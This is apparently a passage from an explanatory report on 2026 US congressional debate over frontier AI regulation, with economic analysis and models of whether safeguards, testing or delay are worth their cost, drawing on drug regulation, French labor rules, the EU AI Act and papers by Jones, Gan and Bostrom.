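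Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a House Democrat from Texas, want a pause too, but they would also ban superintelligence permanently. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. A pause and a ban can look alike in the first year. But someone who supports only a pause may expect researchers to make superintelligence safe eventually, whereas supporters of a permanent ban either doubt this or would not want the technology even if it were safe.

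By December, Sanders had declared a national emergency over AI, though a senator's declaration has no legal force, and had told CNN that colleagues were "beginning to wake up" (Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026).

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Congress's first serious attempt at AI policy was deliberately bipartisan. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, announced the SAFE Innovation Framework. SAFE stood for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability (being able to say why an AI system gave a particular answer). Schumer presented innovation as the main goal and safety as a condition for it, much as Moran did three years later.

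Schumer and three other senators, Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, then held nine closed forums with executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. Their May 2024 roadmap recommended at least $32 billion a year for nondefense AI research and left most questions about regulation to the Senate's committees. No comprehensive law followed. The four senators kept the process bipartisan partly by putting off the decisions most likely to divide them, such as whether to require licenses.

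In May 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal led a hearing at which Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed licensing for the most powerful models. That September they published a framework that included licensing by an independent oversight body. Hawley, a conservative Republican, was therefore sponsoring one of the strictest safeguards now under discussion before any incident like the July 2026 break-ins.

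The parties' leaders moved apart over the next two years. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it said hindered innovation, and Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Until then Republicans could support or oppose AI rules without siding for or against a president, but afterwards supporting them looked like defending Biden's policy and criticizing Trump's.

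Hawley and Blumenthal kept working together and introduced their evaluation bill in 2025. Thune had also worked on AI legislation for years. So fewer Republicans changed their minds in the autumn of 2026 than readers of the headlines might think. The warnings gave people who already wanted rules a reason to push harder, and made it easier for others to say that Congress had a role. Rogers is the clearest example of a Republican who said the warnings had changed his mind. The change was larger among Democrats, because their House leader adopted the goal of slowing AI development, which would have been unusual for a party leader a year earlier.

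Vance may be adjusting as well. In the opinion piece *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) describes the vice president's newer stance as a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans could copy once Trump is gone. Galbraith doubts that the stance is sincere. Even if it isn't, an ambitious politician probably wouldn't adopt it unless he expected Republican voters to like it.

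### Similar motives, opposite conclusions

Trump and Slotkin draw opposite conclusions from concerns about national security. Trump thinks the main danger is losing the lead over China, so he wants American companies to go faster. Slotkin thinks advanced AI is itself a security problem, as nuclear technology was, so she wants the companies to stop while the government catches up. She would also deny China the chips it needs to take advantage of the pause. On chips, at least, she has allies among Republican China hawks, who were renewing a push for stricter export controls in November, according to Business Standard.

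Distrust of large technology companies also leads Republicans to different conclusions. Hawley concludes that the companies should not be allowed to test themselves, while others conclude that the warnings about AI are a trick. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that Republicans in Congress seemed to trust the technology even though they distrusted the largest firms that make it, and scoffed at the warnings as a money grab. Sacks and his allies suspect, more specifically, that the leading companies want rules because rules would burden their smaller competitors. That is a fair worry about some kinds of regulation, but it does not explain why people with nothing to gain from a license, such as a researcher who resigned, gave much the same warnings.

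Enthusiasm for growth does the most to unify Trump's position. In the "hoax" post, he called AI and data centers the greatest engine of economic development in history, bigger than oil or gold. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu argues that Trump is also motivated by the booming stock market and a wish for a place in history, and that he has come to see the AI boom as his own. If Basu is right, evidence about model behavior may not sway Trump much, but a fall in the market or a backlash among Republican voters might.

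Concerns about jobs and children lead some politicians to support AI regulation even though they may have no view on catastrophic risk. In autumn 2025 Hawley introduced a bill with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI, and one with Blumenthal to keep AI companions away from minors. Neither bill would require anyone to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Both make it normal for a Republican to regulate AI companies, which could make the next such vote easier. But a member of Congress could also support both bills and feel that no more regulation was needed.

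In May 2025, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical leaders who had supported Trump, wrote to him in favor of rapid work on useful AI tools but against autonomous machines that are smarter than humans and that nobody can control. Such machines are close to what Sanders wants to ban, although the two leaders agree with him about very little else.

Some Democrats also saw AI safety as a way to set themselves apart from Republicans in the midterms, according to a New York Times report relayed by 정. That gives Democrats an electoral reason to talk about the issue, but also to hesitate before sharing credit for a law.

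### Two readings of the same week

Basu's *Washington's AI paralysis* (Axios, September 14) said consensus on federal regulation was "almost unimaginable this year" and would probably remain so until early 2029, whichever party won Congress. Solender's article, which Axios published the next day, found unusual cooperation between the parties among lawmakers who wanted to regulate AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published the same day as Solender's article, supported Basu's view.

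The two Axios articles mostly describe different people. Basu compares Trump with the Democrats and asks whether a bill could become law. Solender looks at which individual members of Congress are drafting bills together. Members can cooperate widely and still fail to enact a law if the Speaker does not schedule a vote or the president vetoes the bill. Basu allows that pressure might make narrow bipartisan measures possible.

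Solender argues for optimism on the grounds that crises revive bipartisanship, citing the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that Congress passed in 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. But President Biden wanted all three laws, whereas a frontier AI law would have to get past a president who opposes anything robust, which weakens the comparison. Basu was right about 2026, since no frontier AI bill has become law. The forecast for the years to 2029 is less certain, because Trump has since said he would work with Democrats on guardrails and the election changed the number of seats each party holds in Congress.

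Republicans lost more than 40 House seats and at least seven Senate seats, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026). If they fall from 53 senators to 46, Democrats will need six Republican votes to end debate on a bill and 13 to override a veto, assuming every Democrat votes yes. Six looks possible for a narrow bill that Thune and Hawley could both accept, but an override would require 13 Republicans to defy Trump as few have so far. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) cites a Politico report that Hawley's "populist push" is exposing a schism in the party, though this split over AI has not yet produced a voting bloc.

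A compulsory pause divides the parties, because no Republican in the table supports one. A ban on superintelligence also divides them. Republicans disagree with one another about whether Congress should require companies to test frontier models, with Thune and Hawley on one side and Trump on the other. Democrats broadly agree that it should, but disagree about whether testing is enough. A testing bill could therefore win votes from both parties, but its sponsors would have to keep the support of Republicans who fear a slowdown and Democrats who think anything short of a slowdown is too weak.

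## Do safeguards slow AI development or help it continue?

Whether safeguards slow AI development depends on the safeguard. Safety plans and incident reports cost large developers so little that they can hardly slow development, and they may prevent some setbacks. A test that delays a release saves time overall only if accidents are fairly likely or have long-lasting consequences. Licensing and pacing do slow development, so they can be justified only by the harm they prevent. There is little direct evidence, because the first American frontier AI law is little more than a year old. The better studies cover older industries.

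### What Moran's claim requires

George Whitesides, who launched the House caucus with Nathaniel Moran, said Washington often treats AI policy as "a choice between doing nothing and banning AI altogether", which he called "a false choice", according to his office.

Whitesides is plainly right, since audits and incident reports are neither nothing nor a ban. But a middle option can still cost some speed. Moran's claim that "we don't have to choose between innovation and safety" is stronger, and it needs something like this argument:

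1. Without safeguards, there is a substantial chance that frontier AI causes a serious accident or loses the public's trust.
2. Either would set development back a long way.
3. Safeguards lower that chance by enough to make up for the time and money they take.
4. So AI will get further with safeguards than without them.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. An opponent of regulation can accept the first two and still reject the third, because a safeguard might be slow, ineffective or both.

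### How safeguards could help

Safeguards may help AI development by building trust. A hospital or bank may put off buying an AI system that no independent party has checked, so a credible audit could bring in customers. The evidence for this is weak. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article, argues that safety rules and innovation support each other. It cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth, but the survey was about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. Distrust may be slowing AI more through local opposition to data centers, which Quinnipiac found rising in 2026. Much of that opposition is about electricity bills, which safety testing would not lower.

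Safeguards could also prevent an accident that leads to a shutdown or a harsh law. Don Beyer, the caucus's third co-chair, warned against waiting "for a major catastrophe before putting meaningful safeguards in place". Lawmakers may well write a cruder law in the weeks after a disaster than they would have written before it. So far, though, AI accidents have not had this effect. Documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to a Stanford count cited in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026), and no government halted frontier development in response. OpenAI began training a much more powerful model less than six weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Stopping the industry would probably take a far worse accident.

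Clear rules might reduce legal uncertainty, because without them developers have to guess what a court will later consider careful. Abiri's main example is the "sandbox" run by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, in which firms try out new financial products under supervision. It cut the time to authorization by 40 percent compared with the usual process, and participants' funding rose by 15 percent. Abiri also reports that firms that completed testing successfully attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but those firms were probably stronger to begin with. The sandbox also made existing licensing rules easier to get through, so its success suggests that a quick, helpful regulator is better than a slow one but doesn't show that a new rule is better than none.

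Finally, safety research sometimes makes models more useful. The best-known case is training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make models do what people want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. To encourage more such research, *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes making each lab publish a small version of its proprietary model, so that outsiders could study it and find improvements that carry over to the large one.

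This is the best-supported of the four benefits, but it does little to justify compulsory safeguards, because a company will adopt a method that improves its product even if no law requires it. A law matters when a safety measure does not pay for itself, which is also when safety and speed are most likely to conflict.

### The case that safeguards slow development

The most obvious drawback of safeguards is delay. China requires a security assessment before companies release a generative AI system to the public, and Abiri reports that Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for roughly six months during its assessment. If capabilities double every six months or so, a product delayed that long could be badly out of date by its release. The long wait seems to have been an early problem, since most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardized. An American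 test for catastrophic risk would not need to review content, as Chinese regulators do, but a new American regulator could also be slow at first.

Compliance also uses people and computing power. The engineers who know a model well enough to test it for dangerous abilities are often the ones who could be improving it, and chips running tests can't be used for training at the same time. Some compliance costs are fixed. A safety report, for example, takes about as much work at a small company as at a large one, so it takes a larger share of the small company's budget. Rules can therefore give large developers an advantage over small ones, even if the large developers complain about them.

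Rules can also become outdated. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making companies report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. According to the Federal Register (2024), that threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. California adopted the same number a year later to define a frontier model. Omaar (2024) warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that thresholds like this could burden open-source projects and miss capable models. Developers would then be complying with a safeguard that no longer covers the riskiest models.

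Safeguards that delay a model's release also delay its benefits. If a model would help find a treatment, releasing it four weeks later could leave patients without that treatment for four more weeks. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients.

Supporters of regulation usually reply that when a rule stifles progress, the fault lies in its design, not in regulation itself. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes this argument and cites aviation, where flying became much safer as the rules got stricter. The argument has some force, but it can become impossible to refute if people call every rule that slows an industry badly designed. It also helps the case for regulation only if legislatures can be expected to design rules well.

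### When testing saves time

Suppose testing delays a release by 4 weeks and an accident would halt the developer's work for 26 weeks. If *p* is the chance of an accident without testing and *q* is the chance with it, the developer should expect to lose 26*p* weeks without testing and 4 + 26*q* weeks with it. Testing saves time only if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 4/26, or about 15 percentage points.

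That condition is hard to meet. If the chance of an accident without testing is 10 percent, even a test that prevented every accident would lose time, because it takes 4 weeks and avoids an expected loss of 2.6. The table gives the cut in accident risk that testing must exceed to save time. This threshold changes a lot with the lengths of the delay and the halt. The longer halt, 88 weeks, is how long US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people.

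| Delay from testing | If an accident means a 26-week halt | If an accident means an 88-week halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4 points | 1 point |
| 4 weeks | 15 points | 5 points |
| 26 weeks (about as long as ERNIE Bot's) | 100 points, so never | 30 points |

The example leaves out several things, and most of them favor testing. It counts only weeks, not the harm an accident does to people. It treats a week of testing as equal to a week of halted work, although a developer can train its next model while testing the current one. It also assumes that work returns to normal after the halt, but an accident could lead to a law that slows every later release. If the accident were bad enough to end AI development permanently, almost any reduction in the risk would save time.

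It also covers only one developer. Suppose there are five, and an accident at any of them would halt them all for 26 weeks. If all five test, each test needs to cut the risk by only about 3 percentage points to save time, because every developer also benefits from the others' tests. An industry-wide testing rule can therefore save time even when no company would save time by testing alone.

The example leaves out one way testing could slow development further. If developers had to finish testing each model before using it in-house to build the next one, the delays would add up across generations. This matters more as AI systems do more of the research. Nobody knows *p* or *q* for a frontier model, so the example can show what has to be true for testing to save time, but not whether it is true.

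### What an accident did to the drug industry

Thalidomide is among the most studied accidents that changed how an industry is regulated. Companies in dozens of countries sold the drug from the late 1950s, often for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. It never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better safety data.

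The news from Europe still revived a stalled bill in Congress on drug prices and regulation. In October 1962, Congress passed a law that required companies to prove their drugs were effective as well as safe. Until then, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Afterward, it had to wait for approval, which is the kind of licensing now under discussion for AI.

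In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman compared the number of new drugs introduced after 1962 with what earlier trends would have predicted. He found that introductions had fallen by more than half and blamed the law for nearly all of the drop. This probably overstates the law's effect. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, which had no such law, but that the decline was steeper in the United States. Regulation therefore seems to have caused part of the fall. Some of the drugs that never reached the market presumably did not work.

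The case supports the idea that accidents lead to strict laws, and that those laws can slow an industry for much longer than 26 weeks. But it also weakens the argument for safeguards, since American companies got the stricter law because of an accident abroad, even though the American safeguard had worked. Careful AI developers could likewise face a harsh law after a careless developer causes an accident, possibly in another country.

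Abiri reports that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to about 9.9 months in recent years. In 1992, Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for reviewers. The change shows that licensing can become much faster when the regulator has enough staff and fixed deadlines. Abiri also suggests that such procedures can shorten overall development time, but these figures cover only the review, and most of a new drug's development time is spent on the trials before it.

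### What French labor rules did to innovation

The most careful evidence on regulation and innovation comes from French labor rules, not AI. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses a 50-employee threshold to study how regulation affects patenting. When a French company reaches that size, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative, among other duties.

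The economists found that the share of companies that innovated dropped sharply just below 50 employees. Such companies might have differed in other ways, so they also looked at what happened when a company's export markets grew for reasons outside its control. Companies usually innovate more when that happens, but those just under the threshold responded much less. These companies seem to have passed up chances to grow because growth would have brought more regulation.

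Aghion and colleagues then used a model of the economy to estimate the total effect. The rules acted like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and cut innovation by about 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. They reduced incremental patents but not radical innovation, measured by later citations or the novelty of a patent's text. This may be because a company that is going to cross the threshold anyway would rather grow well beyond it.

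A loss of 5.7 percent is real but not crippling, and a reporting law would probably do less harm to frontier AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's law, the RAISE Act, uses the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers as California's. A developer with revenue of $490 million might hesitate to cross that line, just as a French company with 49 employees does. But few AI developers are near the threshold at any given time, and a fast-growing one would hardly stop growing to avoid writing a safety plan. The thresholds still involve a tradeoff, because exempting small companies from the fixed costs also gives them a reason to stay small.

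The study also measures only the drawbacks of regulation. French labor rules protect workers and were never meant to prevent accidents that stop an industry, so the study cannot show whether the benefits of safeguards that do prevent such accidents would outweigh their drawbacks. Economists disagree about how labor rules affect innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite earlier work that linked stronger protection against dismissal in American states to more innovation.

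### What compliance costs

Official and private estimates of the burden of reporting rules are small for companies of this size. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 proposal to take 5,000 hours a year in total across at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculated this as 333 hours per company. With only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. Three industry groups told the department that its figure was far too low. Trump repealed the executive order behind the proposal before the estimate could be tested.

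Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, also asked three AI chatbots to estimate the hours. They gave 280, 380 and 1,140 for the first year, so only one was far above the official figure. Rinehart's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) used the same method for an early version of New York's bill and got 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 for each later year. The chatbots' figures are guesses, but government estimates are not much better, since a federal review of 200 of them found large errors in both directions.

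Even the highest guess, 2,810 hours, would cost a frontier developer roughly $280,000 at about $100 an hour, a rate that California's economists have used for lawyers. That is less than 0.06 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold.

Estimates for Europe look higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that puts the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act at up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost, and another that puts it at up to €400,000 for some systems. Those costs could make a small company's product fail, but €400,000 is less than half of one percent of what it takes to train a model that costs $100 million.

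The state laws cost little to comply with, partly because they require little that is new. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found that modest state bills that mirrored existing company practices became law, while the most demanding ones failed. The low costs of these laws are therefore a poor guide to what stricter ones would cost. These estimates of hours also exclude the computing power that tests use and the revenue a company loses while it waits for approval, which would probably be the largest costs of a licensing law.

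### Why Europe postponed part of its AI Act

In 2026 the European Union delayed some of its AI rules shortly before they were due to apply. The European Parliament approved the change on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It became law in July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

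The delay applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Their providers were supposed to meet requirements such as risk management and record-keeping from August 2, 2026. They now have until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 if the system is part of a regulated product such as a toy or a lift. The delay did not cover the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which are the part of the Act closest to American frontier AI law.

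The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the date was changed because the technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise companies. These delays had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", and keeping the original date risked raising costs significantly. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the Council of the EU, adds that the change would make Europe more competitive and give companies greater legal certainty.

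Critics of regulation can fairly point out that the EU admitted to underestimating the burden. But the preamble attributes the burden more to missing standards and authorities than to the requirements themselves, which fits the argument that companies benefit from clear rules. Both sides should be able to agree that a legislature ought to have standards and staff ready before a duty takes effect. Congress would face the same problem with any bill requiring tests for dangerous capabilities, since the science of such tests is newer than most of what the EU was trying to standardize.

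The delay does not prove that regulation explains why Europe has fewer leading technology companies. Abiri relays legal scholar Anu Bradford's view that digital rules impose real costs, especially on small firms, but that shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets matter far more.

### Which safeguards help and which cost speed

The case that safeguards help AI development continue is strongest for incident reporting. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to find break-ins of its own that it had missed. A reporting duty would make this kind of learning routine and take perhaps a few hundred hours a year. Better security and properly isolated test environments probably also help, because they prevent break-ins without delaying releases. Publishing a safety plan takes very little effort, though a weak plan prevents little.

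Audits and government tests could slow AI development or help it continue, depending on how they are run. They cause little delay if the testers work alongside the developer during training and the law sets a deadline for their answer. They cause much more if testing starts only when the model is finished, or if a new agency has too few people to do it. The effect of liability also depends on how the law is written. A law that spells out what counts as reasonable care could reduce uncertainty, while an open-ended threat of lawsuits would add to it.

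Licensing usually trades speed for safety. The FDA's history suggests that money and deadlines can shorten the delay considerably, but Congress took thirty years to act. Pacing and a pause slow capabilities on purpose, so Moran's claim applies to them only if an uncontrolled race would end in a disaster that stopped development for longer. Anyone who supports them for another reason is accepting slower progress in exchange for lower risk.

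## How much delay is extra safety worth?

Delaying advanced AI by a year is worth it if the delay cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than the share of AI's benefits lost by waiting. Most people who have modeled the choice would accept something like that rule, but their answers range from launching at once to waiting for decades. They differ mainly in what they think the extra time would achieve and whose losses they count. These models treat the speed of AI as society's choice and leave out competition between developers.

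### When a year's delay pays

Suppose AI will either go well or destroy everything of value, and a year's delay loses 1 percent of the value of a good outcome. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, going ahead now is worth, on average, 90 percent of the value of a good outcome. After a year, a good outcome is worth only 99 percent as much, so delay is better if it raises the chance of a good outcome above 90/99, or about 90.9 percent, which means lowering the risk by about 0.9 percentage points. If the starting risk is 50 percent, lowering it by about half a point is enough, because society has only an even chance of getting the benefits that delay would shrink.

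The table shows how much a year's delay adds to the average outcome, or takes from it, in percent of the full value.

| Risk now | The year removes none of the risk | The year removes a tenth of it | The year removes half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| 10% | −0.9 | +0.1 | +4.1 |
| 50% | −0.5 | +4.5 | +24.3 |

Two people who disagree only about the size of the risk can therefore want opposite policies. If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk, someone who puts the risk at 2 percent should oppose the delay, while someone who puts it at 50 percent should strongly favor the delay. How people use the year matters just as much, because a delay that does nothing to lower the risk is a loss even when the risk is 50 percent.

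Each further year of delay adds less safety. If the risk starts at 10 percent, safety work halves it every year, and each year of delay loses 1 percent of the benefits, the first three years are worthwhile. The fourth is not, because it would only cut the risk from 1.25 percent to about 0.6 percent.

That 1 percent figure is invented, and the answer depends on it too. If a year's delay reduced the benefits by 5 percent, a 10 percent risk would have to fall by 4.7 percentage points to justify the delay, but if it reduced them by 0.1 percent, a fall of less than 0.1 percentage points would be enough.

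### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The example takes the value of a good outcome as given. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, derives it from what people gain by being richer and living longer. In the working-paper version, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, consumption grows by 10 percent for each year that society uses advanced AI, and each year also brings a 1 percent chance that the AI kills everyone. Society chooses when to stop. Its well-being, or utility, depends on consumption per person, c:

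u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

The curvature γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant ū makes being alive worth more than that.

Another year of AI is worth having as long as the growth it brings exceeds the extinction risk multiplied by the value of a year of life. Jones puts that value at about $250,000 for an American, roughly six times yearly consumption. At a 1 percent risk, the expected loss from a year of AI is equivalent to 6 percent of consumption, while growth adds 10 percent, so society should start using AI. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the expected loss is 12 percent and society should never start.

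How soon society stops using AI depends on γ, the curvature of utility. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the value of life rises slowly. Society uses AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, well-being has a ceiling. Utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's American level, so it is 6 today and can never reach 7. Even infinite wealth would raise well-being by only a sixth, so society stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4 percent risk of extinction.

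Longer lives change the result. In a second version of the model, society decides once whether to adopt an AI that raises yearly growth from 2 to 10 percent. If it adopts the AI, it faces the whole extinction risk immediately. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| Curvature | AI brings faster growth only | AI also doubles life expectancy, from 100 to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
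| γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The benefit of extra consumption has a ceiling that doesn't apply to extra years of life, so the case for accepting a large risk depends much more on medical advances than on economic growth. Even if AI is the greatest engine of economic development in history, as President Trump has described it, that growth alone would justify a risk of only 2 to 5 percent at the higher curvatures, where the value of additional consumption falls faster.

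Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that should accept less risk than the table shows. The model leaves out safety research, so it can show when a risk is too high but not how long to wait for a lower one. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added pauses to the model, and after a later correction to the code, pausing was sometimes the best choice.

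### Waiting to learn about harms

Delay can also be worthwhile when nobody makes the technology any safer, if people use the time to find out how dangerous it is. Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 20 percent chance of doing permanent harm worth 300. Adopting it everywhere now is worth 20 on average. If waiting a year reduces the benefits to 95 but reveals whether the technology is harmful, waiting is worth 76 on average, because society can reject a harmful technology. Society would have much less reason to wait if it could quickly undo the harm.

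In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how many sectors adopt a technology such as generative AI while society learns about the risk of misuse. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. They also find that if the harms are large and grow in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technological growth calls for slower adoption. A more powerful technology offers greater benefits but also does more damage when it goes wrong, so it becomes more important to learn about the risk before adopting it widely.

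Firms that do not bear all of the harm adopt AI at the wrong pace, and a single rule for every sector generally does not fix this. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that a tax combined with limits on use in particular sectors might work best. The economic model is about adoption, so it supports a slower rollout in risky sectors more directly than it supports a limit on training new AI models.

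The result can also reverse if people learn about a technology mostly by using it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) summarizes a 2025 model by Joshua Gans in which learning from use generally favors faster adoption.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider a company that can learn whether a technology is good or bad either by scaling it up, which is irreversible, or by waiting. The company gains more than society does if the technology is good, or loses less if it is bad, so it is inclined to go too fast. It may also know things the regulator does not.

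They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows or wants. The limit caps how far the company can scale up in each period, and the regulator revises it as evidence arrives. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose with its own information. A company that goes slower than the cap has probably found something worrying, or is leaving itself room to stop if it does, and society benefits from that caution too.

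Of the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. A new president with different aims could still abandon it. The proof shows what form the rule should take, but not how fast the limit should be.

### Waiting to make AI safer

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models delay as time for safety research. It covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. The main numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. The developer gives 50 percent of its computing power to making models more capable, 45 percent to customers and 5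 percent to safety research.

A regulator wants to promise that the danger will stay below about 5 percent a month and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety research, the final model's danger would be 57 times that limit. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, and each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if safety research gets all of the computing power. That adds up to about 17 months, which is within the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take at least 34 months or so, and no rule could keep both promises.

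One plan is to spend the first 12 months entirely on safety and then develop AI at the original pace. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development at the original pace then takes an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. This leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as assumed. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is as productive as assumed, starting with 7.5 months of it can be enough, and customers lose 4.1 percent of that value.

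By the rule in the worked example, this trade is well worth making. But Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The size of the benefit is therefore partly an assumption.

Slowing down can also raise the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, holding capability research to a small share of computing power makes catastrophe 5.4 percentage points more likely, because people are exposed to dangerous models for longer. In the worked example, by contrast, the only harm from a wasted year was lost benefits.

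Some extra safety may need no delay. In the companion paper, Gan considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while leaving capability research alone, so every new capability still arrives on time. Customers would lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise have had during the 18 months. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent.

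### What waiting costs people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people already alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that superintelligence would cure aging and raise that to 1,400. If the choice were now or never, launching superintelligence would increase their life expectancy even with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone.

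Society can also wait, however, and the best delay depends on the starting risk and how quickly safety work reduces it. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
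| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A short wait is enough if safety work moves very fast, but if it moves very slowly, waiting adds too little safety to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

The best delay depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average and die at a constant rate, which means 2.5 percent die each year. But the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites are only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, since most people are far from old age. With that rate in Bostrom's formula, the 8-month delay in the table becomes about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because today's population would die faster as it aged, but the best delay would still be years instead of months.

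Bostrom also considers the possibility that safety work goes fastest once human-level AI exists but before its wide release, when researchers can study the real system. In that case, it is often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A badly run pause could backfire by coming too early and discrediting later ones, pushing AI development into military programs, or becoming permanent.

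### Why the answers differ

Counting future generations would change Bostrom's answer most. A year's delay is a large loss to someone who may die during it but a tiny part of humanity's whole future, so even a small cut in extinction risk could justify a very long wait. Bostrom notes that he made this argument in 2003. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the LessWrong forum, he told a critic that counting only existing people was not a view he endorsed "all-things-considered".

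Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, the best time is the start, because early safety knowledge protects every later model. Bostrom expects the most useful work to come late. Gan also tested a case closer to Bostrom's view, in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge stops being useful. The best starting date moved to the tenth month, but a 12-month pause starting then cut the risk by 48 points, only slightly more than the 45 points for one at the start.

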